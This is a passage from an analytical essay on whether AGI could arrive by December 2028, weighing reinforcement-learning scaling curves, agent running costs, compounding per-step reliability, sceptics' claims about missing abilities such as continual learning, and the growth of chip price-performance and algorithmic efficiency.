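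Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out what the compute buys. They gave models mathematics problems, held back 1,000 of them for testing, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

*R₀* is the pass rate at the start, and *A* is the ceiling that the model approaches with unlimited compute. *C_mid* is the compute that achieves half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. With *B* equal to 1, a run that uses ten times *C_mid* achieves 91% of the possible gain, so more compute can add at most the remaining 9%.

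The best recipe for an 8-billion-parameter model had a ceiling of 0.61. Unlike the plateau in MMLU-Pro scores, this ceiling can't be a side effect of the 100% limit, because 39% of attempts still fail. It seems to be a real ceiling for that model trained in that way. Doing one part of the calculation at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, though, and a larger model had a higher ceiling. The curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run also matched the result at 100,000.

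That is only a doubling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that predictions were highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning. It also found that a straight line against the logarithm of compute fitted the data about as well as the S-curve, because the plateau appears only very late in training. Most published runs therefore can't show how close they are to their ceiling. A forecast for December 2028 also requires extrapolating by far more than a factor of two.

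Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimated the returns to compute for OpenAI's models from the company's charts. On AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, letting the o1 model reason with 100 times as much compute raised its score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in compute for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to only 66%. Training therefore gained about half as many points for the same increase, so going from 20% to 80% by training would take 10,000 times the compute. OpenAI's chart for the next model, o3, had a similar slope.

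Earlier studies suggest that using 100 times the training compute, the step between GPT generations, improves a model about as much as using 1,000 times the inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so matching the improvement of a GPT generation would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

Such training has still delivered gains for little extra compute, because it started so small. If it uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by about 9%. Once the two are equal, as xAI's charts suggested they were for Grok 4 in July 2025, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. After that, each tenfold increase raises the total almost tenfold. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before this route became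 too expensive.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin. It comes from slopes on a few charts, and OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of the original chart. OpenAI also had little reason to make this training efficient while it was such a small part of the total. In Khatri's experiments, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of a common older one.

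Doubling the slope halves the number of orders of magnitude in Ord's estimates, so a factor of 10,000 becomes 100 and a factor of a million becomes 1,000. Khatri's models were far smaller than o3, so the new numbers aren't reliable enough for a forecast either. But Ord's estimates are too sensitive to the slope to support a firm claim that this kind of scaling is nearly over.

### Compute spent on longer reasoning

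Companies pay for training once, but they pay for reasoning every time someone uses the model. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses METR's chart of time horizon against spending to calculate what agents cost per hour of human work replaced. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for tasks that take a person 45 minutes, and about $120 an hour, the same as a software engineer, for two-hour tasks. For tasks at the limit of its ability, which it would get wrong half the time, o3 cost $350 an hour.

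GPT-5 needed a total of about $10 for the 45-minute task and $240 for the two-hour one. The second task was 2.7 times as long and cost about 25 times as much, so each doubling of task length near the model's limit multiplied the cost by almost ten. A human engineer would have charged twice as much for each doubling. Ord warns that the chart covers few models and that METR's prices for OpenAI's models may have been too high. An error that applied equally to all of GPT-5's costs would not change the ratio between the two tasks' costs, though.

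Results from 2026 show the same steep rise in cost near the top.

- *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested agents on AI research and engineering tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.790 at an average of $89.90 per task, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50. The last 0.018 multiplied the cost by more than five.
- In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which uses long tasks on a computer's command line, the cost per solved task ran from $19 for Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 to $838 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which solved the most.
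- *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 18 models on 507 routine business tasks, 20 times each. The cheapest cost 13 cents per successful attempt.

On the terminal benchmark, every model spent at least 83% of its budget on tasks it never solved. GPT-6 Astra spent an average of $101 on each task it solved and $664 on each one it didn't. Much of the high cost of frontier work therefore comes from models continuing to work on tasks they won't solve, which developers may be able to fix without any change in the scaling laws.

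On the business tasks, the model with the lowest cost per success was not the cheapest for dependable work. GPT-6 Astra was the eighth cheapest of the 18 models per successful attempt but the second cheapest per task completed correctly all 20 times. A company that has to clean up after each failure might save money by choosing a model that costs more per success.

These prices also fall quickly. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that reaching a fixed level of ability gets five to ten times cheaper every year. In April 2025, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens. In December it took 5 million and cost about a third as much. At Epoch AI's estimated rate, an agent that costs ten times as much as a person when it first manages a task would match the person's price in 12 to 17 months. High running costs are therefore a better argument against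 AGI being widely used in 2028 than against its existing by then.

### Small gains that compound

The best reply to the whole objection concerns long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of finishing *n* steps is pⁿ. The number of steps it can finish with probability *s* is

H = ln s / ln p

A model that is 99% reliable per step has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, and raising its reliability to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps.

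| Reliability per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to its score on a short test, but it lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether real models behave like this. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. On every turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so a failure means the model made a mistake in carrying out the instructions it was given.

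Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Larger ones stayed accurate for many more turns, with no sign that the benefit of size was shrinking, though there were at most four sizes in each family. Yet even the best model in this part of the experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. At a constant error rate, that would mean getting only about 95% of the steps right. It did much better than that on the first step, so its errors were becoming more frequent.

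To find out why, Sinha and colleagues put false totals into the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes this record contained, the more the model made, and larger models were just as prone to this. Models trained to reason before answering were not affected. Reasoning also let them do far more in a single turn. Models answering directly failed when they had to add up a list of more than six words, while GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors are equally likely at every step, GPT-5 made one in about 10,000 steps and Gemini one in about 500, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per step allowed GPT-5 to handle a list 18 times as long.

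Adding up numbers is a very artificial task. Real work allows many possible plans and gives agents many chances to notice and fix mistakes. Because they can recover, agents should do better than the formula predicts. Ord had earlier proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human work, but he now accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that the rate falls as a task goes on.

The reply has a more serious problem. Compounding means that halving the error rate doubles the task length, but the halving still takes just as much compute. If errors per step fall in line with the reducible loss, doubling the length of task a model can finish takes 90 times the compute. Two years of compute growth at four or five times a year would then make that length only about 1.5 to 1.6 times as long, whereas METR's trends imply 11 to 64 times as long over the same period. If those trends continue,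 errors on useful steps must be falling far faster than the loss, because of reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, better methods and models that catch their own mistakes.

So the argument from compounding refutes critics who measure progress in percentage points, as Shukla does, but it is much weaker against Ord, who counts how much compute each improvement takes.

### Which reading of the objection survives

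Two of the three readings of "scaling linearly" are wrong, because companies don't add equal amounts of compute each year and costs rise more slowly than compute as chips improve. The third reading, that compute must multiply to produce steady gains, is consistent with Kaplan's and Hoffmann's laws, Altman's rule and Ord's criticism. They differ on how large the multiple is, what each gain is worth and how long anyone can keep paying.

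If training compute grows four to five times a year, it will increase 16- to 25-fold over the two years to December 2028. Under Hoffmann's law, putting all of that compute into pre-training would cut the reducible loss by 35% to 39%. That is about two-thirds to three-quarters of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and better methods would reduce the loss further. Nobody can say whether a step of that size is enough for AGI, because no scaling law specifies the loss at which AGI appears.

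## Asking whether something besides compute is missing

Some critics think today's systems lack an ability that better text prediction will never produce, so they don't dispute the calculations about GPUs. Their claim becomes testable once they name the ability and say what would show that a system has it.

### What the sceptics think is missing

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, takes the firmest position. He grants that large language models are getting very good at writing code and will become more useful. But in March 2026 he said "it's not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", The News International reported in *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he still considered them a dead end in July. His start-up, AMI, has raised $1.03 billion to develop world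 models. These learn how the world works from sights and sounds as well as words, and they predict what an action will lead to.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, takes a milder view and wants new ideas as well as large computers. He calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", as quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

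Hassabis told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI probably needs "one or two more big breakthroughs", in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning. But he rejected LeCun's view and was sure that large models would be a key component of AGI. The only question, he thought, was whether they would be all of it.

In March 2026, Altman bet that there was "another new architecture to find", as big an improvement as transformers were over LSTMs (quoted by Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*). The transformer is the 2017 network design behind today's language models, and LSTMs were the design it replaced. Marcus's headline goes further than the quotation. Altman said that a much better architecture probably exists, but he could still think the present one will reach AGI.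 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made that prediction about text models in April: "it is going to go to AGI" (quoted by Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*).

Marcus fairly counts Hassabis among those who have lost faith in pure scaling. But Hassabis now expects AGI in two to three years, and in April he named compute as the biggest bottleneck, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Someone who thinks scaling is not enough still needs an argument about how long the missing piece will take to find before concluding that AGI is far off.

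### Learning on the job

Continual learning means getting better through experience after training has ended. Developers freeze a model's weights before release, so nothing that happens afterwards changes them. According to heise online's article *Google DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis says today's AI has a "goldfish brain" because it loses whatever it looked up during a session when the session ends.

Durable memory is a smaller requirement than learning from experience. An agent can save notes to a file and read them the next week, but that is more like leaving instructions for a stranger than becoming experienced. To test for memory and learning separately, a company could keep an agent on the same job for two months, then give its notes to a copy of the agent as it was at the start. If the first agent applies in week eight something it heard once in week one, it has memory. If it also does better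 than the copy on cases new to both, it has learned something that isn't in the notes.

METR's time horizons barely measure this ability, because METR compares models with people who are new to a project. An employee in their second year is harder to match, and a model that doesn't retain what it learned on the job the day before may never do so.

How hard the gap is to close depends on why it exists. In the comments on an Astral Codex Ten essay, one reader suggested that the reason is mostly commercial, because developers release a new model every couple of months and a customer whose copy had learned on the job would have to start again after each upgrade. If that is right, companies will close the gap when it becomes profitable. Another reader cited the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that later training can't turn a system that began by imitating people into a real continual learner.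 If Byrnes is right, companies will need to start over with a different kind of system.

There may already be a counterexample. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that Safe Superintelligence was about to release a language model that updates its weights while it reads a document. The report relied on unnamed experts and a tester at an unnamed company, so it is a rumour rather than evidence. Still, it suggests that a model that learns as it reads is something to look for, and that Sutskever's "research" may produce another language model.

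### Learning from few examples

People learn from much less data than machines do. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a post from November 2025, gives the example of AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated human games, then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself. A professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar practiced over 2,500 times as long. The post adds that many skills, such as psychotherapy or closed-door negotiation, leave few records to train on.

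Driving gives a similar contrast. Transformer's writer qualified for a Florida licence after 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, or about a 130,000th of Waymo's total. That ratio exaggerates how much practice the system needed, since Waymo's cars went on adding miles long after they could drive. It also leaves out the 16 years a 16-year-old learner has already spent seeing and moving, whereas AlphaStar was trained only on StarCraft.

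A language model is more like the teenager. Its general training is enormously expensive, but afterwards it can often pick up a new task from a handful of examples in the prompt. The rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence of this, because the player has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment by trying things. So models can learn quickly within a session and lastingly in training, though training takes far more data. The sceptics are asking for a model that can learn quickly and lastingly at the same time.

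Slow learning is a serious obstacle in work that is rare, private or always changing, and a minor one elsewhere. A reader of Astral Codex Ten imagined employing an agent that retains what it learns but needs 100 times as many demonstrations as a person. If a colleague needs five to ten, the agent would need 500 to 1,000. No office would give that many demonstrations of a task that only it does. But if a thousand offices share the task, a developer could pool one demonstration from each, which is roughly what training already does.

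To measure the gap, testers have to invent tasks after a model's training has ended and count how many examples the model and a person each need to reach the same score. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a judge designs the tasks and keeps them secret until the test, so developers can't tune their models to them.

### New concepts and conjectures

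Another argument in the November 2025 post was that language models had never produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific or technical field. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 have refuted it. It was one of five arguments for the post's forecast of a less than 1 in 1,000 chance of AGI by the end of 2032, and a forecast that confident is hard to justify without all five.

A narrower version of the argument has not been refuted. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds patterns in data, deduction draws conclusions from rules, and abduction invents an explanation. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI has mastered induction and is quickly mastering deduction. Models can also manage ordinary abduction, such as choosing the disease that best fits a patient's symptoms, but he thinks they cannot invent a cause that nobody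 has yet described.

His example is general relativity. A model learns by reducing the error in its predictions, and Newton's theory of gravity left hardly any error to reduce. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to a hidden planet. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* recounts his argument that a system trained only to improve the fit would have added a planet too. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* makes the same point about electromagnetism. A system trained on the measurements of the time might have predicted them perfectly without ever finding radio, which followed from Maxwell's simpler equations.

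In February, months before the big proofs, Hassabis said that finding the right question is much harder than solving a conjecture (Sharma, in *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*). The distinction between new ideas and new concepts therefore predates the proofs, which counts against any accusation that the sceptics changed their standard in response to them.

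Recent results in physics fall on the side of the line where he would expect them.

- Researchers at Yale and elsewhere re-examined 250 answers that physics benchmarks had marked wrong and found only 12 real physics errors by the models, as The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reported. John Sous of Yale expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem. Whether it can carry out research from start to finish is "not clear yet", he says.
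- An OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, according to Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟*. The physicist Suvrat Raju said that current models still lack "scientific taste", the ability to choose a question worth studying.
- In November the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted an 83-page approach to quantum gravity, after using about 400 million tokens of GPT-6 Astra's output and input on it. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes the reactions as mixed, and the critic Peter Woit called it a publicity stunt.

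A physicist guided the quantum-gravity work, so even if it proves correct, it will be hard to establish who supplied the new ideas. A clean test needs a record showing that the AI chose both the problem and the method.

### Physical skill

LeCun holds that intelligence begins with action rather than words. Meta's V-JEPA 2, a world model of the kind he favours, enabled a robot to move named objects on command, though it had not seen them before. This is a real result, but the robot is still far from being able to do a plumber's work.

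Progress in robotics may be quick. Hassabis said in February that he expected significant breakthroughs in the field within two to three years. The AI researcher Ege Erdil doesn't expect full automation until about 2040, but he told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that he thinks AI will control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027. A good test would time the robot against a person, in homes and with objects that are new to the robot.

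This gap affects only some forecasts. Amodei's powerful AI has no body, so it could arrive while robots still struggled to fold shirts. Hassabis's January definition required an athlete's control of a body, so being able to fold laundry would not be enough to meet it.

### How long a missing piece takes to find

Optimists can point to abilities that once seemed to be missing and that models then gained through modest changes of method. The best recent example is step-by-step reasoning, which came from reinforcement learning that at first used very little compute. Genewein and colleagues note that gains in algorithmic efficiency have come largely from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. But efficiency gains let a model do the same thing with less compute, so they don't show that small changes can supply a missing ability. Examples of gaps that closed also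 leave out the ones that didn't, such as continual learning, which researchers have been working on since the 1980s.

The blogger Scott Alexander grants the sceptics their premise in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in May 2026, and asks how long a new paradigm would take. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *a* years will probably last about *a* more. The transformer was nine years old, so the median wait for an advance as big is another nine years. The chance of one within *t* years is

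P = t / (a + t)

which gives a 25% chance within three years. The same formula can be applied to smaller and larger advances on Alexander's list, for the two years to December 2028.

| Missing piece is as big as | Age in 2026 | Chance of another by December 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 years | 50% |
| The training that produced chatbots (2022) | 4 years | 33% |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 18% |
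| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 11% |

The sceptics agree that something is missing, but their disagreement about how much is missing matters more. LeCun and Marcus want to go back at least as far as the transformer, while Hassabis's list might need only advances like the top two. If two separate transformer-sized advances were needed and they were independent, the chance would fall to about 3%.

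These percentages are crude because each comes from a single date and gives the chance of some comparable advance, which might not supply the ability in question. Alexander's list also contains a 43-year gap, from 1967 to 2010, so anyone who thinks AI is in another such gap will think the formula's estimates are too high. Alexander thinks they are too low, because the field has far more researchers than it used to and AI is starting to do research itself. But the field may most need help with choosing goals, which current models do less well than running experiments.

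Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and a similar delay would rule out 2028 for anything not yet invented. Alexander replies that most of that time was spent building up computing power, which the companies now have. Sutskever makes the same point about research with big computers, which lets a laboratory try a new design at a useful size within weeks. Large purchases of GPUs would then help even if the transformer never leads to AGI. Byrnes goes further in *Foom & Doom 1* and expects the next paradigm to need very little training compute. If he is right, shortages of chips or electricity would not hold it back.

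Alexander's other argument is less convincing. He expects laboratories to stay with language models while scaling works, then spend a few confused months trying existing alternatives before progress resumes at the old rate. This assumes the laboratories will notice when scaling reaches its limit. If models keep improving at mathematics and programming but never become able to learn on the job, revenue and benchmark scores could rise for years, and no laboratory would have to switch. The argument also assumes that one of the existing alternatives will work.

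### What would count by December 2028

Hassabis's proposed test is to train a model only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it finds general relativity. Researchers have tried the training step on a small scale. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. A trial called Machina Mirabilis gave an AI early twentieth-century knowledge in the hope that it would find relativity and quantum physics, but it found neither, according to Berecki's *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina*.

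Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes checking for leaks by asking a model about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Correct answers about events after the cutoff reveal a leak. Wrong answers don't prove that nothing leaked, as the paper acknowledges, and a single misdated physics lecture could be enough to spoil the test. The people running the test also know the answer and could give it away through their choice of questions.

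The 1911 cutoff is also a problem because Einstein had published in 1907 the idea that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable, so the model could read it. Zahavy concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's starting assumptions. The 1911 test would therefore give the model part of the insight it is supposed to test for. The other reported version, in which a model with the knowledge of 1901 must reach the discoveries of 1905, avoids this problem.

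Failure would show little in either version of the test. Far less text survives from before 1911 than a frontier model trains on, so the model would be weak for reasons unrelated to creativity. Nearly every physicist alive at the time would also have failed. NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports Musk's objection that the test defines superintelligence rather than AGI. He is right under most definitions of AGI, but not under Hassabis's. Zahavy and Marcus would find it very hard to explain away a success if no later text had leaked into the training data.

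| Ability | Would count for the developers | Would count for the critics |
|---|---|---|
| Learning on the job | After two months, an agent beats a fresh copy that has its notes | Agents improve only when the developer releases a new model |
| Learning from few examples | An agent lastingly learns an unseen task from about as many examples as a person | Lasting improvement still takes hundreds of times as many |
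| New concepts | Scientists adopt a concept from a problem an AI chose, or a model passes the 1911 test without leaks | AI solves harder and harder problems, but people still choose them |
| Physical skill | Robots do ordinary chores in unfamiliar homes at human speed | Robots work well only where they have practised |

Results in the middle column would support the developers' date, but they would count against Marcus only if scaling up present methods produced them. If a new architecture produced them, Marcus would be right about scaling and Hassabis would be right about the date. Both sides would need to agree beforehand on what counts as a new architecture, because one of Alexander's readers already says that current AIs are no longer language models.

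## Estimating how fast effective compute can grow

The growth of effective compute depends on three factors, which multiply:

growth of effective compute = growth of spending × growth of price-performance × growth of algorithmic efficiency

If spending doubles in a year, chips provide 50% more computing power per dollar, and methods become three times as efficient, then effective compute grows ninefold (2 × 1.5 × 3). The first two factors give the growth in physical compute. Researchers can check this against chip sales, which is useful because company accounts rarely separate spending on AI chips from spending on buildings and ordinary servers.

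### The latest rates

The first four rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November. The last is the estimate by Genewein and colleagues used earlier.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 times |
| Compute used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 times |
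| Cost of training them | 3.5 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | About 3 times |

The computing power of chips sold grew about sixfold in 2023, so growth has already slowed a lot. It may have slowed further after 2024, but Epoch AI finds the apparent slowdown statistically insignificant, and it may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

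If performance per dollar rises 49% a year, spending has to grow by a factor of 2.5 / 1.49, or about 1.7, each year for the computing power sold to keep growing 2.5-fold a year. That is a factor of 2.8 over two years. If chips stopped improving, spending would have to grow 2.5-fold a year, or 6.25-fold over two years, so the bill for 2028 would be more than twice as high as if they kept improving.

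Epoch AI got the 49% by adding up the peak performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter and dividing by what buyers paid for them, in 2025 dollars. The 90% interval runs from 36% to 66%, which would mean that spending grows by a factor of 2.3 to 3.4 over two years. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A two-year forecast therefore depends on how many new generations of chips arrive in that time and how much each improves performance per dollar.

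The two rates for training are consistent, since 3.5 times the money at 1.49 times the performance per dollar gives 5.2 times the compute. But they mostly describe the years up to mid-2025. The largest run with a known size is still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. If the fivefold trend has continued since then, the record should now be about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, though nobody outside the companies can confirm that. At the same rate, it would reach 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by December 2028.

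### The argument that chips have stopped improving

Tim Dettmers disputes the second factor in the formula. He teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and is known for methods of running models at low numerical precision. His essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, published on December 10, 2025, is the best-known argument that hardware limits will halt AI progress.

Dettmers starts with the time and energy it takes to move data. A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and fetching takes more time and energy as the distance grows. Smaller transistors reduce the time and energy needed for arithmetic, but help much less with fetching. For example, a chip's large caches, which hold data near the processing units, use the same technology as its small ones but are slower because their contents are further away. Memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. Designers could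 easily add far more arithmetic units, but the memory couldn't supply them with data fast enough.

From this he concludes that GPUs reached their best performance for the price around 2018. Since then, he argues, manufacturers have added features that each give a one-time gain. His list includes high-bandwidth memory, Tensor Cores (units that multiply whole blocks of numbers together), and shorter number formats, which went from 16 bits to 8 and then 4. Dettmers has published research on which formats work best, and he thinks any further change would only trade memory for speed. Better ways to connect chips within a rack or data centre still help, but he expects those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.

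The last step of his argument is economic. He says steady progress in every field takes exponentially growing resources. While GPUs improved exponentially, they supplied the extra resources, and companies paid roughly linear costs for linear gains. Now costs must grow exponentially, which leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling". Counting from the essay's date, scaling should end between this month and December 2027.

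Dan Fu, who leads Together AI's work on kernels, the low-level programs that run on GPUs, wrote a reply called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he accepts that hardware has limits but thinks the industry is nowhere near them. Training runs such as DeepSeek-V3's often use only about 20% of their chips' computing capacity, and chips that answer users' questions often use less than 10%. Fu also points out that models lag behind hardware. The models people were judging in late 2025 had been trained on older chips, and developers had yet to train on clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest ones. Together AI sells computing services, so it benefits if customers accept Fu's argument.

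The two men disagree about less than the titles suggest. According to The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), when they debated in January, both said that AI agents were already very useful, and Dettmers thought agents should write more than 90% of code and text.

### What the chip data show

Epoch AI's price data contradict the claim that performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Nvidia's GB300, which buyers began receiving in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but is roughly 200 times as powerful, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. That is growth of 49% a year over nine years. Shorter number formats alone can't explain this growth, because the measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. A chip that did twice as many calculations at half the precision would score the same.

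Still, Dettmers is partly right about the slowdown. The A100, released in 2020, offered about ten times the performance per dollar of the P100, partly because of its Tensor Cores. The GB300, released five years later, offered 3.7 times the A100's performance per dollar, a gain of about 30% a year. Chips have therefore improved more slowly since 2020, although the chips that companies bought in 2025 averaged 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024.

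Dettmers's history of costs is harder to defend. If better GPUs had been supplying the exponential growth in compute, the cost of frontier training would have risen slowly, but it has risen 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Frontier training compute has grown by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and performance per dollar by 0.17, so better chips can explain only about a quarter of the growth. Companies were already paying exponentially rising costs when he warned that they would have to. An end to hardware gains would make scaling more expensive, but it would remove only the smaller source of growth in compute.

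The data from 2026 mostly concern memory and the connections between chips, which Dettmers considers the bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The agent measure accounts for memory and communication between chips, so hardware improved fastest in the areas he thinks are hardest to improve. For example, Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that a rack of GB300s ran 61,400 agents at once per megawatt of power, against 2,600 for the older H200.

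That result is consistent with Dettmers's view, because he expected rack-level gains to continue into 2026 or 2027, but it shows how large those gains were. He also seems to be right about which part of the hardware is under strain. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, found that agents' long conversations strain the capacity of high-bandwidth memory, so operators have to move some of the data to slower storage.

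Software also produced a big gain, as Fu predicted. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, recorded a 100-fold increase in how fast hardware ran one new model within 26 days of its release. Much of that gain must have come from the low starting speed, since engineers had hardly begun to adapt their software to the model on the first day. But it suggests that a chip's peak speed is a poor guide to the speed its owner gets.

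Fu's argument has the same weakness that Dettmers sees in GPU features, because a company can make each gain in utilisation only once. Going from 20% to 40% doubles the useful compute. Going from 20% to 100%, which no real system reaches, would multiply it by five, about as much as 21 months of growth at 2.5-fold a year. Fu has good grounds for expecting progress to continue through 2028, but higher utilisation can't sustain exponential growth for long.

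The first of Dettmers's two years is now over and companies are still scaling, but his forecast could yet come true in 2027. The price data end in December 2025, the month he published, so they test his account of the past better than his prediction. Rubin will be the first real test of the prediction. If buyers get no more performance per dollar from Rubin than from Blackwell, that will be evidence against the 49% trend continuing.

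### Whether better methods need more compute

The threefold rate for algorithmic efficiency is the least certain number in the formula, because researchers can't count methods as they count chips. They usually estimate how much less compute new models need to reach the same loss as old ones. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) did this for models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year. Its interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a gain of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold per year.

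Falling prices reflect more than algorithmic progress. Epoch AI found that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level chosen. Better methods contributed to the fall, but so did cheaper chips, smaller models and lower profit margins. Entering a 900-fold price cut into the formula as algorithmic progress would therefore count the cheaper chips twice.

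A more serious problem is that some methods help only at large scale. An earlier estimate had credited better algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations of the period on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Innovations they did not test, but which other researchers had measured, added less than another tenfold. Most of the remaining gain came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, whose advantage grows with compute.

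A 22,000-fold gain over 11 years is about 2.5-fold a year, which describes developers who kept building bigger models. A 100-fold gain over the same period is only 1.5-fold a year, which is closer to what a developer stuck at small scale would have seen. A slowdown in chip purchases could therefore reduce effective compute both directly and by shrinking the gains from new methods. The formula leaves out the second effect because it treats the factors as independent.

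The finding also gives some support to Dettmers, who thinks the transformer is close to the best design physics allows. If most of the past gain came from one design change and nothing comparable follows, the old rate is too high an estimate for the next two years. But the study ends in 2023, before companies began training models to reason, and reasoning brought large gains for little extra compute.

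Dettmers's own work shows what a small budget can achieve. In January 2026 he described how five researchers, starting with 32 GPUs, trained a coding model that could match or beat its "teacher", a larger model, on a company's private code. Generating the 7,000 training examples took 19 GPU-days, and the researchers found the method without any large experiments. But the method needs a teacher that somebody else has already trained, so it is better evidence that a small budget can transfer existing ability to another model than that it can advance the frontier.

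The rate could also be much higher. METR's assessment of Anthropic seemed to imply that methods now improve 2.8 times as fast as before. If so, a threefold yearly gain becomes about 22-fold (3 to the power 2.8). This is a rough figure for one company, but unlike the studies of 2012 to 2023, it covers a period when AI was already doing part of the research.

### Growing faster than the chip supply

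Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year, while the computing power of new chips has grown 2.5-fold a year. Training compute can grow faster for a while if developers train for longer and the leading ones take a growing share of the world's chips, as they have done.

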